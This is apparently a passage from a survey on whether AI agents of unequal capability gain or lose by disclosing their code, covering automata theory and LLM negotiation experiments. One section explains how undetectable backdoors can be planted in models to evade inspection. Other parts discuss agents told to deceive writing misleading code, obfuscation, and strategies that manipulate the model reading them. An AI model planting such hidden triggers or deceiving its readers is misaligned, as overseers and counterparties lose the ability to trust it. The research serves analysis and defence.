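The stronger agent can also avoid the problem by submitting a short program to act in its place. The seller's agent could replace its network with a one-line delegate that sells at $90 or more and refuses anything less. The retailer's agent can read this line even if it could never understand the network that wrote it. A delegate that is too long to read can carry a proof about its behavior, which is close to the original purpose of proof-carrying code. In a textbook chapter on the method, Necula calls the program that carries the proof an agent.

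A delegate can make the stronger agent's commitment clear without making it fair. If the seller's agent has read that the retailer will pay up to $100, it can send a delegate that refuses anything below $99. The retailer's agent can verify this perfectly and does best to accept, so the retailer keeps $1 and the seller gains $14. Becoming readable has therefore also let the stronger agent commit first and leave the weaker one to respond. The retailer is still better off than with no deal, but it could have done better by committing to $86 before the seller's agent chose its delegate.

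The delegate also lacks any ability the stronger agent leaves out of it. It can't respond to an unexpected offer or notice a fraud that its designer didn't foresee. If the delegate consults the original network in difficult cases, the weaker agent again has to understand that network, at least for those cases. A delegate therefore suits a simple, well-defined exchange better than a long negotiation.

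### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

A stronger agent that doesn't want to simplify itself could let the weaker agent inspect its network for as long as it likes. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows why this may not be enough. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get a loan approved by slightly changing the application, such as the last digits of the amount. On ordinary applications, the model is as accurate as one without a backdoor.

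They constructed backdoors against two kinds of inspector. A black-box inspector can submit inputs to the model and see its outputs, but can't look inside. The backdoor against this inspector can be added to any model and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The model checks whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest and, if so, changes its answer. To find even one input on which the model misbehaves, the inspector would have to forge a signature, which is infeasible if one-way functions exist.

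A white-box inspector sees everything, including the weights and the training data, and would notice a signature check in the code. The construction against this inspector uses random Fourier features, which pass the data through many randomly chosen waves. The trainer follows the standard algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient inspector can tell the result from an honest model if a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard. The problem is, roughly, to tell a faint, noisy wave in an unknown direction from pure noise. It is hard as long as certain problems about lattices, or high-dimensional grids, are hard. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on similar assumptions. A related construction for networks with one hidden layer relies on the difficulty of finding a planted group of mutually connected points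 in a random graph.

"Efficient" here covers any inspector limited to polynomial time, so the result also applies to a stronger inspector unless it can break the cryptography. Two superintelligences that inspect each other could so face the same difficulty. In the shipping example, a network could ship the unit in every test the retailer's agent runs, but keep it when the order number contains a secret signature.

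Later work has extended the result to larger networks, with restrictions. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes one extension that covers arbitrary networks and language models but relies on a form of code scrambling that is still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random compression of the data. The backdoor it describes lets the trainer alter any input substantially while barely changing the output. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power could hardly distinguish the tampered network from an honest one, because honest networks also contain pairs of very different inputs that produce nearly the same output. The trainer knows where these pairs are, and nobody else can find them efficiently under standard cryptographic assumptions.

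Bogdanov and colleagues also report a weakness in the earlier work's construction based on random Fourier features, and they credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with pointing it out. Someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that are at least as effective as the backdoor, so the backdoor, though undetectable, gives its owner no special power.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who influence a model only through the labels on its training data. If such an attacker teaches the model to recognise a trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn to recognise it too. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, and an agent that controls its own training can tamper with the random numbers used in training or write the weights directly. The result is therefore more useful against outsiders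 who corrupt a model's data than against a stronger agent that prepares its own code.

These results don't stop an honest agent from proving that its program behaves well. If the seller gives a sound proof that its program always ships after predicting payment, that proof covers every order number, including those with secret signatures. No such proof exists for a program with the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a supplier could also prove that it ran the agreed training algorithm with random numbers that the customer supplied or that the two sides generated together. This would take the supplier considerably more work than ordinary training, and it suits suppliers who provide only computing power better than those who contribute their own expertise. The Airlock avoids the problem differently, by blocking forbidden actions whether or not a backdoor caused them.

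### What a proof leaves out

A proof establishes only the property it states. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't say that their dates must match. An agent could satisfy every clause and still deliver a useless trip. A proof that the seller's agent will ship a unit doesn't establish that the unit works. A stronger agent is likely to be better at finding such gaps, and may itself have proposed the wording. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using other AI agents to look for outcomes that satisfy the contract but that the parties wouldn't want. This would help only if the weaker side has access to an agent that is capable enough and that it trusts.

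Some terms are also hard to state exactly. In the travel contract, an AI model chosen in advance rates the hotels, and its rating counts as the truth. The proof then shows that the model rated the hotel at least 7, but a hotel could write its description to get a higher rating.

The proof must also apply to the program that will run, since the seller could swap in a different one after disclosure. The Airlock relies on remote attestation, in which a computer's hardware produces a signed report of the software it has loaded. Both parties compare this report with the software they agreed on, so they have to trust the hardware and its manufacturer but not the machine's operator. The report does not cover a second machine that the seller might use to act outside the agreement.

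### The cost of acting on reasons others can follow

An agent that acts only on reasons others can follow may perform worse. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, combined a search through possible moves with a neural network that judged how promising each position was. Anyone can list the moves in the search, but the network's judgement reflects a huge number of past games and has no short explanation. AlphaGo would play worse if it had to rely more on search and less on the network, as would a human master who played only moves that they could justify in words.

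Kirchner and colleagues found a similar trade-off, which they call a legibility tax. Training a model only for correct answers made it more accurate but made its solutions almost unreadable. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the model trained to be checkable reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct.

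Kim and Lee reduced the loss in accuracy by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem as accurately as it can, and the other rewrites the solution so that a smaller model can check it. In their experiment, the solver scored 57.0% and the rewritten solutions 56.9%, while a single model trained to do both scored 22.3%. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

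The division works well for mathematics because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was found. It works less well where no short proof exists, as for most good moves in Go. An agent forced to justify such a move may give a plausible argument that played no part in its choice, so refuting the argument would not change the move. An agent's explanation of why it intends to keep a promise therefore gives the other side little security unless the explanation also constrains what the agent will do.

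For many agreements, the constraint can be narrow. The seller's agent can use its full network to choose suppliers, forecast demand and set a price, as long as a short rule controls whether it ships. The constraint limits the agent more if keeping the promise requires judgement, as with a promise to give good advice.

### Establishing what a program will do

If the stronger agent has built its code to be checked, a much weaker agent can check a proof that the code has a stated property in every case the proof covers. The weaker agent doesn't have to understand the rest of the program or be able to find the proof on its own. This is enough in the shipping example, because the retailer's agent only needs to know whether payment will lead to delivery of the unit.

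If the code was not built to be checked, the weaker agent may only be able to test it. Suppose it runs the program on 1,000 randomly chosen cases and sees no defection. It can then be about 95% confident that the program defects in fewer than 0.3% of cases of that kind. But it learns almost nothing about how the program behaves in a case the other side has chosen, and one hidden trigger is enough to break a one-time agreement.

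The weaker agent can also learn from a missing proof, and how much it learns depends on how easily a cooperative agent could have supplied one. Suppose half of all stronger agents would cooperate if the weaker agent did, and the other half would always defect. If 90% of the cooperative ones attach a proof, an agent without one is cooperative with probability 0.05/0.55, or about 9%, well below the one-third that makes cooperation worthwhile in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If only 10% of them can produce a proof, the probability is 0.45/0.95, or about 47%, and the weaker agent does better to cooperate. Better proof tools would therefore make it harder for stronger agents to gain trust without a proof.

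## How large the gap must be, and what disclosure adds

It is hard to determine how much stronger one real program must be to predict another, but game theorists have worked out the exact answer for finite automata, a simple kind of program, in zero-sum games that repeat for a very long time. The stronger agent has to be larger by an enormous factor if the weaker agent keeps its program private, but doesn't have to be larger at all if the weaker agent discloses it.

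### Automata and their size

A finite automaton makes a fixed move in each state, and the opponent's move then determines the next state. The four-state machine that blackmails its opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma is one example. Researchers measure an automaton's ability by its size, which is its number of states. An automaton with 100 states can play any list of 100 moves over and over, using one state for each move.

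Suppose the weaker agent can use at most *k* states and the stronger agent at most *m*. They play matching pennies, with the weaker agent as the hider. Before the game, each agent privately picks an automaton, possibly at random. The two automata have at most *k* × *m* combinations of states, so their play eventually enters a loop. Each agent's long-run payoff is its average payoff over that loop.

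### Predicting a private automaton

An agent gains almost nothing from a moderately larger automaton. In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Ben-Porath (1991) proved that the weaker agent can secure nearly the most it could guarantee by randomizing, which is 0 in matching pennies, unless the larger automaton's size *m* grows exponentially with the smaller one's size *k*. If *m* is only *k*² or *k*¹⁰, the stronger agent's advantage disappears as *k* increases.

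The weaker agent tosses a coin *k* times, writes down the results and repeats that list forever. Suppose *k* = 100 and the stronger agent is an automaton with 1,000 states, so it begins each pass through the list in one of those states. From any given state, it guesses 50 of the next 100 moves correctly on average, and its chance of guessing 75 or more is about 1 in 3.5 million. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 states leads to 75 or more correct guesses is therefore below 0.03%. More passes don't help the stronger agent, because each one begins in one of the same 1,000 states.

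*Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) gives the number of states, *m*, that the stronger agent needs to predict a weaker agent with *k* states in any zero-sum game, whatever the payoffs. The logarithm of *m*, divided by *k*, must reach the logarithm of the number of moves available to the player with fewer. In matching pennies both players have two moves, so *m* must be about 2ᵏ. If the weaker agent had ten moves and the stronger agent two, 2ᵏ states would still be enough, because the stronger agent only has to know which of its own two moves is the better reply.

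At that size, the stronger agent can succeed by random search. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* describes an automaton that contains a vast collection of random lists, each a guess at the weaker agent's next *k* moves. It works through one list until a guess is wrong, then starts the next. Each list is entirely correct with probability 1/2ᵏ. During a run of *k* correct guesses, the weaker agent's automaton must return to a state it has already been in, because it has only *k* states. From there it will loop as long as the stronger agent repeats the same replies. The stronger agent now jumps back to a random point in its list. With probability 1/*k* this is the right point, and the stronger agent wins every round from then on.

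Each list therefore works with probability 1/(*k* × 2ᵏ), so 3*k* × 2ᵏ lists give the search about a 95% chance of success. Each list takes up *k* states, so the automaton needs about 3*k*² × 2ᵏ states. Neyman and Spencer's threshold leaves out factors such as *k*², which grow much more slowly than 2ᵏ.

The stronger agent has an advantage even with fewer than 2ᵏ states. Neyman and Spencer showed that with 1.999ᵏ states it already wins almost every round, because its lists don't have to be perfect. A list of 100 guesses with at most three mistakes still wins at least 97% of the time, and there are about 167,000 times as many such lists as perfect ones, so the search can be much shorter.

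*Recent Developments in Learning and Competition with Finite Automata* (Neyman 2006) gives a formula for smaller gaps when the weaker agent doesn't react to its opponent's moves. An automaton with *m* states can store at most log₂ *m* bits about a list of *k* moves, or (log₂ *m*)/*k* bits per move. Half a bit per move is enough to guess about 89% of moves correctly in matching pennies, and a tenth of a bit is enough for about 68%. These figures are exact only in the limit of large *k*. For *k* = 100, half a bit per move would require about 10¹⁵ states.

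The stronger agent also doesn't need to choose at random. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) proves that a single automaton with 2ᵏ states, multiplied by some power of *k*, can eventually win every round against any automaton with *k* states. Ben-Porath's earlier construction tests every possible opponent in turn, which would take about 10⁴³⁴ states for *k* = 100. Makarov's needs far fewer because the winner only has to predict how its opponent behaves while losing. There are about 10⁴³² different automata with 100 states, but fewer than 10³⁵ different ways for them to behave while losing. So an agent can predict another perfectly while knowing very little about the rest of its program.

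### The same opponent with its code disclosed

If the weaker agent discloses its 100-state automaton after drawing it, the stronger agent needs only 100 states of its own. It copies the automaton, keeps the copy in step with the original, and plays the best reply to the copy's move in each state. This follows directly from the definition of an automaton, and Ben-Porath gives a short proof. Some 100-state automata can't be beaten with fewer states.

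The weaker agent can instead disclose only the probabilities, by announcing that it will toss a coin 100 times and repeat the results. The resulting list still protects it against every automaton with fewer than about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, states, even one whose designer knew exactly how the list would be made.

| What the weaker agent discloses (*k* = 100) | States needed to win nearly every round | Rounds the search may take |
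|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About 10³⁰ | About 10³⁶ |
| How it will draw its automaton | About 10³⁰ | About 10³⁶ |
| The automaton it has drawn | About 100 | None |

If one agent discloses its automaton, the other no longer needs to be larger to win. Two agents with 100 states each would be evenly matched if both kept their automata private, but if only one disclosed its automaton, the other would win every round.

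The table applies when the weaker agent makes all its random draws before the game. If it can instead toss a private coin each round, a one-state automaton is enough to protect it against a predictor of any size.

### When a program is too long for its reader

Its size can also protect a disclosed program if the reader is small enough. Neyman proved that some fixed lists of moves are nearly safe to publish if they are much longer than *m* log *m*, where *m* is now the reader's number of states. The proof is a counting argument. If 8,000 moves are chosen by coin toss, any particular 100-state automaton has a probability below 10⁻⁴⁵⁰ of guessing three quarters of them correctly. There are only about 10⁴³² such automata, so at least one list must defeat them all. Its owner could publish it in full, and no 100-state automaton could guess three quarters of the moves correctly, even if its designer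 had studied the whole list.

An agent 80 times larger than its opponent can disclose a fixed plan that the opponent can't fully use, while it can copy anything the opponent discloses. This one-way reading requires a far smaller size gap than predicting a private automaton does.

The margin is smaller still if neither side can see the other's moves during play. Renault, Scarsini and Tomala (2007), in *Playing off-line games with bounded rationality*, studied players who each commit to a repeating list of moves, one of them after seeing the other's list. If the player who sees the other's list can use up to 100 moves, it wins every round against any list of 100 moves or fewer, but gains only about 0.01 per round against a suitable list of 101.

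The reason is that 101 is prime. If the reader repeats a list of 100 guesses, each guess eventually meets every one of the other agent's 101 moves equally often. The reader can't match particular guesses to particular moves, so it can only exploit an imbalance in the other agent's list, such as 51 heads and 50 tails, by always guessing heads. The reader's limit matters here more because it restricts which lists the reader can line up with than because it measures strength.

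### Slightly different, identical and feigned strength

Li and Deng (2025), in *Will AI Trade?*, use the same arithmetic to ask when two computationally limited agents can reach an equilibrium. Each agent commits to repeating a list of moves, and its computing power is the length of that list. In the main version of the model, agents must use their full power, so an agent with a power of 101 must repeat a list of exactly 101 moves.

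Agents whose powers are large and nearly, but not exactly, equal can get arbitrarily close to an equilibrium in any two-player game with finitely many moves. Li and Deng illustrate this with matching pennies, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0. The player who wants the coins to match repeats heads, tails, while the other repeats heads, tails, tails. Over six rounds, each position in one list meets each position in the other once, and each player wins three rounds. The first player could win four by always playing tails, an improvement of 1/6 per round. With lists of 100 and 101 moves, each balanced as evenly as possible between heads and tails, neither player could gain more than about 0.005 per round by changing lists.

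The equilibrium can disappear when both players have equal power. If both lists have 100 moves, each move in one list always meets the same move in the other. At least one player then wins no more than half the rounds and could switch to a list that wins all of them. The other player would then want to switch too, and so on endlessly.

The same thing happens if agents may feign weakness by using less power than they have. An agent with a power of 101 that must use all of it can hardly exploit a balanced list of 100 moves. If it can choose to use only 100, it can line up its list with the other and win every round. Li and Deng prove that, in matching pennies, one of the players can then always gain at least 1/3 per round by changing its list, whatever their powers are. If the player with the longer list wins less than two thirds of the rounds, it can shorten its list to the other's length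 and win them all. If it wins at least two thirds, the other player can swap heads and tails throughout its own list and win at least two thirds instead.

They attribute this to uncertainty, since an agent can no longer infer its opponent's behaviour from its maximum power. Their proof instead relies on a player being able to choose a better list in response to its opponent's actual list, as it could if the lists were disclosed. The proof also doesn't allow players to choose a list at random. If each player could secretly toss one coin and then play heads forever or tails forever, neither could gain by changing its strategy, and feigned weakness would make no difference. The result is therefore most relevant to agents that exchange finished programs and can still revise them. In a game like matching pennies, these agents might keep revising forever.

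Li and Deng treat this endless adjustment as a form of trade, which stretches the usual meaning of the word. They also compare their players to language models, whose weights stay fixed during use. But a language-model agent can still react to its opponent's moves, because it normally sees them in its input.

### From automata to AI agents

The exponential gap matters less when the agents' interests are not directly opposed. In Gilboa and Samet's blackmail, for example, a small automaton does well against an unlimited opponent. More generally, the work of Ben-Porath and Neyman and Spencer implies that, in a long repeated two-player game, the size gap affects the possible equilibrium payoffs only by changing the players' security levels. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both security levels are 1 with or without random choice, so the range of equilibrium payoffs is the same whether the stronger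 agent has *k* states or 2ᵏ or more.

The search for a private automaton would also be extremely slow, since 10³⁶ rounds at a billion rounds per second would take about 30 billion billion years. An opponent of unlimited size could learn much faster, but it would gain nothing until the weaker agent's list of random moves ran out, as with Budinich and Fortnow's limited supply of coin tosses. An AI agent that makes a single deal gives a stranger little chance to learn its program from its behaviour, but disclosed code can be used against it from the first move.

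The number of states can be a misleading measure of ability. *On Finite Strategy Sets for Finitely Repeated Zero-Sum Games* (O'Connell and Stearns, 2003) compares two programs that each have about a million states. One plays heads about once every million rounds and tails otherwise, which takes only 20 bits of memory to keep count. The other repeats a random table of about a million moves, which takes a million bits. Even a program with 10³⁰ states may need little more than 100 bits, since a counter with 100 binary digits can run through every list of 100 moves. The paper cites a 1989 proof by Stearns that a player needs only proportionally more memory than its opponent to defeat it. An exponential gap in states can therefore require only a modest gap in memory, although the search still takes an impractical amount of time.

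This makes the figure of 10³⁰ a poor guide to how much larger a real AI system would have to be. The figure of 100 applies better to real systems, because it depends only on running a copy. The stronger agent can copy a neural network's weights without understanding them, but it needs enough computing power to run the network as fast as the game requires, and the same inputs and random draws as the original. If the weaker agent's program reads from a private database or draws fresh random numbers, the copy will behave differently from the original.

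Ben-Porath also leaves out the resources needed to choose a strategy, counting only those needed to carry it out. This hardly matters in matching pennies, because the best reply to a known move is obvious. In a negotiation, disclosure may let the stronger agent run a perfect copy of its opponent and test offers on it without giving anything away, but the agent still has to search many possible sequences of offers for the one that gets the best price.

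Finally, privacy fully protects the weaker agent only if its program is hard to guess. If it uses one of 1,000 well-known programs, each with 100 states, Ben-Porath's method of testing every possible opponent in turn needs at most 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 states instead of 10⁴³⁴. A company that buys a standard negotiating agent and leaves its settings unchanged may already have disclosed most of the agent's program.

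## What experiments with AI agents show

Automata theory gives exact results, but the programs it covers are far simpler than any commercial AI agent. Experiments with language models study more realistic agents, with less exact results. In many of these experiments, the agents exchange messages but never see each other's code, so the results show how much a gap in capability matters when agents can't inspect each other.

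### Unequal agents with sealed code

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) was a week-long market in which AI agents traded the belongings of 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, its model Claude interviewed the employees about what they would buy or sell and at what price, and their answers became their agents' instructions. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents posted offers and haggled in Slack, a workplace messaging program, without consulting the employees.

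Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each employee's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The employees learned of this only after the study. They exchanged goods according to one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

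In the mixed markets, people whose agent was Opus completed about two more deals than people whose agent was Haiku. Across all four markets, the same item sold for $2.68 more if Opus was the seller and $2.45 less if Opus was the buyer. These differences are large given the median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

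The employees didn't notice the disadvantage. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred Opus's set of deals and 11 preferred Haiku's, a difference that could be due to chance. People with a weaker agent may therefore see no reason to be careful about what it discloses.

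Anthropic assigned the models at random but not the trades, so the price differences may overstate Opus's skill at haggling if it was also better at finding promising trading partners. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices after Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave those instructions.

Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, tested six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in three bargaining games. In one, a proposer suggests how to divide a stock of resources it holds. The other agent can accept or bargain further, but both get nothing if they don't agree before the last turn. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept an average of 83.35 as proposer against GPT-4.1 mini. The paper gives the total only as *C*, but if *C* was 100, GPT-4.1 mini received at most 16.65 on average. Some of the difference probably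 comes from the advantage of proposing.

Another of their games reduces this problem by having every model play both roles. A seller with a cost of 40 and a buyer with a value of 60 negotiate a price, so they have 20 to divide. Each model played 20 games in each role against each of the six models, including itself. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents in both roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the second-best seller but a poor buyer. GPT-4.1 mini did much worse than GPT-4.1, although the two score similarly on general benchmarks. General capability is therefore an imperfect guide to which agent will bargain better.

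Even the better bargainers, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were predictable. When each model played 100 games against itself, higher opening offers usually led to higher final prices. The rank correlation was 0.91 for Gemini and 0.78 for Claude, where 1 would mean they always did. Sellers with different costs also tended to open at the same round numbers, such as 50. An opponent could learn these habits by playing against the same commercial model, without seeing anyone's code.

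### What agents give away in conversation

Sealing the code does not keep an agent's information private if the agent reveals it in conversation. In the supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), buyers truthfully disclosed their type, a private fact about their position, in about half of their turns and made deceptive disclosures in 1.4% to 4%, depending on their type.

*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) measured how a single sentence disclosing an agent's information affects a negotiation. The opponent followed fixed rules, so the researchers could repeat a negotiation with and without the sentence. When both versions ended in a deal and the agent had not already disclosed the information by itself, the sentence lowered the agent's normalized surplus (its gain from the deal on a common scale) by 0.30 to 0.32. Across all negotiations, the sentence made a deal 11 to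 18 percentage points less likely.

Even a opponent that is only a few lines of code can profit from such information by rejecting any offer below a price that the other side has revealed it will pay. The experiment therefore measures how much an agent loses by disclosing information, but not whether it loses more to a more capable opponent.

### How well models read strategic code

How much agents gain from exchanging code depends on how well they understand it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured part of this skill with SPARC, a test that asked models whether each of 239 strategies would cooperate for ten rounds. The researchers found the right answers by running each strategy against a partner that always cooperates. They also tested the models on obfuscated versions, in which a program had replaced every name with a meaningless string but left the logic unchanged.

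The table shows the accuracy of some of the weakest and strongest models. OpenAI's o4-mini is a reasoning model, so it has only one score for each version of the code.

| Model | Original code, direct answer | Original code, step by step | Obfuscated code, direct answer | Obfuscated code, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small (24B) | 40.2% | 79.7% | 41.5% | 73.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 56.4% | 75.1% | 43.6% | 65.6% |
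| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 85.1% | 78.0% | 83.8% |
| o4-mini | – | 87.6% | – | 84.2% |

Mistral Small scored below the 50% expected from chance when it answered directly. Reasoning step by step nearly doubled its score and narrowed its gap with o4-mini from 47 percentage points to 8. A weaker agent can therefore make up for much of its lower skill by spending more time on the code, at least when the programs are short.

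Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that obfuscation made only a minor difference overall. But with step-by-step reasoning, it lowered the score of Qwen 2.5 (7B) by 9.5 points and that of GPT-4.1 by only 1.3. A stronger agent might be able to widen the gap in understanding by obfuscating its program.

The models did worse on programs that make random choices, probably in part because the code doesn't determine what the program will do. A program that cooperates with 90% probability in each round has a 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, chance of cooperating in all ten rounds. The best prediction is that it will defect at least once, but if the correct answer came from a single run, even a model that understood the code perfectly would be wrong 35% of the time. These programs may also be harder to understand, but the accuracy scores don't separate the two causes.

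These scores probably overstate how well a model could check a hostile opponent. The strategies come from a public research library, so their programmers had little reason to mislead a reader. A hostile opponent could choose the one program in a hundred that a particular model misjudges. The test also fixes the partner's behaviour, but a conditional cooperator's move depends on the program it faces.

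### Equal agents that see each other's programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had models write programs to play against each other. Kimi K2, a model from Moonshot AI, wrote the programs for both players. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, both players saw the program their opponent had used in the previous stage, then wrote a program to play ten rounds of a game. The programs could also read each other's current code while they played.

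The agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and collect coins. A player gains 1 point by collecting a coin of its own colour and loses 2 when the opponent collects a coin of that player's colour. The researchers told some agents only to maximize their score, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive whenever it would help.

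The deceptive agents did not do substantially better than their opponents, although they often tried to exploit weaknesses in the other program and were the only type that regularly wrote code designed to mislead its reader. Every type of agent scored best against the cooperative agents, which lost only a moderate amount to the other types. In a simulation where successful types spread through a population, agents that only maximized their score took over in the Coin Game, while both cooperative and deceptive populations were stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

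The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In later stages, the model that wrote the programs did most of the reading, and it saw the opponent's previous program before writing the next one. Disclosure could therefore still matter, and a second model, acting as judge, classed only 9.9% of later programs as showing no reaction to the opponent's previous program.

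Both sides used the same model, so the experiment shows how a difference in goals affects play but not how a difference in capability does. An agent told to deceive can't easily outwit an opponent that is equally good at reading code. A stronger model with the same instructions might have done much better.

*Who Should Know What?* (2026) also paired copies of the same model, but varied what each agent knew about the other's preferences, values and costs. Extra information did not always improve outcomes, even when the models and rules stayed the same. Duclaux and colleagues found that transparency increased cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they simulated short programs.

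Having one model interpret every strategy also removes differences in reading ability. In *The Open Strategy Dictator Game*, an online tournament, people submit a few paragraphs describing how their agent behaves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then plays each strategy, deciding how to divide a sum of money after reading the recipient's strategy. One commenter objected that the best entry might be one that manipulates the model reading it. The organiser replied that people review the entries and reject clear attempts to do so. Two agents exchanging code directly would have no such reviewer, so a weaker agent that uses a language model to read its opponent's code could be worse off than one that doesn't read it.

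### Unequal agents that see each other's programs

In *CodeClash*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) had models of unequal strength write programs that competed in a game and revise them between rounds. The models normally saw only the results, but in one variation GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also received a copy of their opponent's program from the previous round. Each pair played ten tournaments of 15 rounds.

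| Model | Rounds won, code private | Rounds won, code visible | Rounds in which it looked at the opponent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.8% | 74.6% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.0% | 53.2% | 99.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.2% | 22.7% | 52.9% |

GPT-5, which was already winning most often, did better with disclosure, and the other two models did worse. This is weak evidence that disclosure benefits the stronger agent. Each model played only 20 tournaments, and the rounds within a tournament are not independent, so changes of this size could be due to chance. GPT-5 also hardly looked at its opponents' code, so it is doubtful that reading the code explains its gain.

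According to the paper's main text, the game was Core War, in which programs try to disable each other inside a simulated computer, but according to an appendix it was Halite, a game about controlling territory. The results fit Halite better, because GPT-5 has the highest rating of the three models in Halite, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 is far ahead in Core War.

*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) gave models less choice about whether to look at an opponent's code. Five models of different strengths each wrote programs to beat a fixed opponent over five rounds, in four games from *CodeClash*. They received either the rules alone, a reconstruction of the opponent's program based on its play, or the program itself. Every model won more often with the reconstruction than with the rules alone, and more often still with the real code.

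Here the weaker models gained the most from the code. GPT-5 initially had a large advantage from it, but this advantage shrank because GPT-5 learned to beat the opponent without the code. DeepSeek-v3.2 and Grok-4.1-fast improved little with experience, so the code remained valuable to them in every round.

Rahmani and colleagues also report that each model gained most against the opponents it had struggled with when it had only the rules. This result is less convincing than it looks because they calculate the gain by subtracting the win rate without the code from the win rate with it. An unlucky run without the code therefore makes the gain larger.

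These results don't contradict the argument about one-way reading, because the weaker models could understand their opponents' programs, which had at most a few hundred lines. When both sides can follow the code, disclosure may narrow the gap by giving the weaker agent information it couldn't have worked out itself. But the experiment doesn't show who would gain from an exchange, because the opponents could neither read the models' programs nor change their own.

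The reconstructions also show that secrecy may give a program little protection from a capable observer. Twelve models watched programs whose code was hidden and tried to write copies of them, in some cases after designing test opponents to draw out revealing moves. GPT-5 closed 72% of the gap between a simple starting program's moves and the original's, while the weakest model closed 34%. Disclosing the code would therefore have given GPT-5 less new information than it would have given the weakest model.

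### Having information and using it

An agent can have its opponent's code and still fail to use it well. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write programs to play rock-paper-scissors, using information about programs from earlier stages of the same process. They scored its programs against 43 human-written ones. The score was the average result plus the worst result.

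When Gemini had only one attempt, it scored about 64 with a plain-language summary of the earlier programs and −54 with their source code, though the scores with source code varied widely between runs. Without any information about the earlier programs, it scored −479. When it could test and revise its program, it scored 122 with the source code and 68 with the summary. The code contained more useful detail than the summary, but Gemini needed repeated trials to benefit from it. An agent with more computing power can run more trials, so it may benefit more from the same disclosure even if its opponent understands code equally well.

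When negotiating, models seem to struggle with planning. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that models could mostly work out the other side's position but failed to use it to coordinate their concessions over several turns. Their opening offers and their habit of accommodating the latest proposal mattered more. Until models plan better, a stronger agent may gain less from reading a complex negotiating strategy than the theory suggests. It would still gain from reading a price limit, which takes no planning to exploit.

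### The combination nobody has tested

The main experiments differ in whether the agents are equally capable, who can see the code, and whether both sides can gain from an agreement.

| Experiment | Models | Who sees the other's program | Can both sides gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Unequal | Neither | Yes |
| Ríos and colleagues | Unequal | Neither | Yes |
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | Identical | Both | Yes |
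| Yang and colleagues | Unequal | Both | No |
| Rahmani and colleagues | Unequal, against fixed programs | Only the model | No |

None of these experiments gives unequal models access to each other's code in a game where both could gain from an agreement. Researchers have mostly tested the capability gap and disclosure separately, and the combined effect may not be the sum of the two. Disclosure could make the gap matter more if the stronger agent makes better use of the code, or less if the weaker agent learns something it couldn't have inferred.

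Project Deal shows why it is hard to guess whether inspection would shrink or widen the stronger agent's advantage. The agents' instructions included the lowest prices their owners would accept. If the agents had exchanged instructions, Haiku could have read an Opus seller's minimum as easily as Opus could have read Haiku's. Opus's advantage might then have shrunk, since part of its skill may have been in working out what the other side would accept. But if the agents had also exchanged their models' weights, the advantage might have grown, because whoever had more computing power could have rehearsed the negotiation against a copy of the other agent.

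The existing results also can't show whether unequal agents would manage to cooperate. Two copies of Kimi K2 probably write programs in a similar style, which makes it easier for each to understand the other's. A model gains nothing from being understood in the *CodeClash* games, so they don't test whether a stronger agent would simplify its program to win a weaker one's trust. Greater capability may also make a model less willing to cooperate. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) cites a benchmark in which stronger reasoners defected more readily in games played only once.

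A direct test would pair a strong model with a weak one, and each model with a copy of itself, in the same negotiation. Each pair would play with neither program visible to the other side, with only one visible, and with both visible. Researchers could then compare the stronger model's advantage with and without disclosure, and use the evenly matched pairs to see how much of the change came from disclosure alone.

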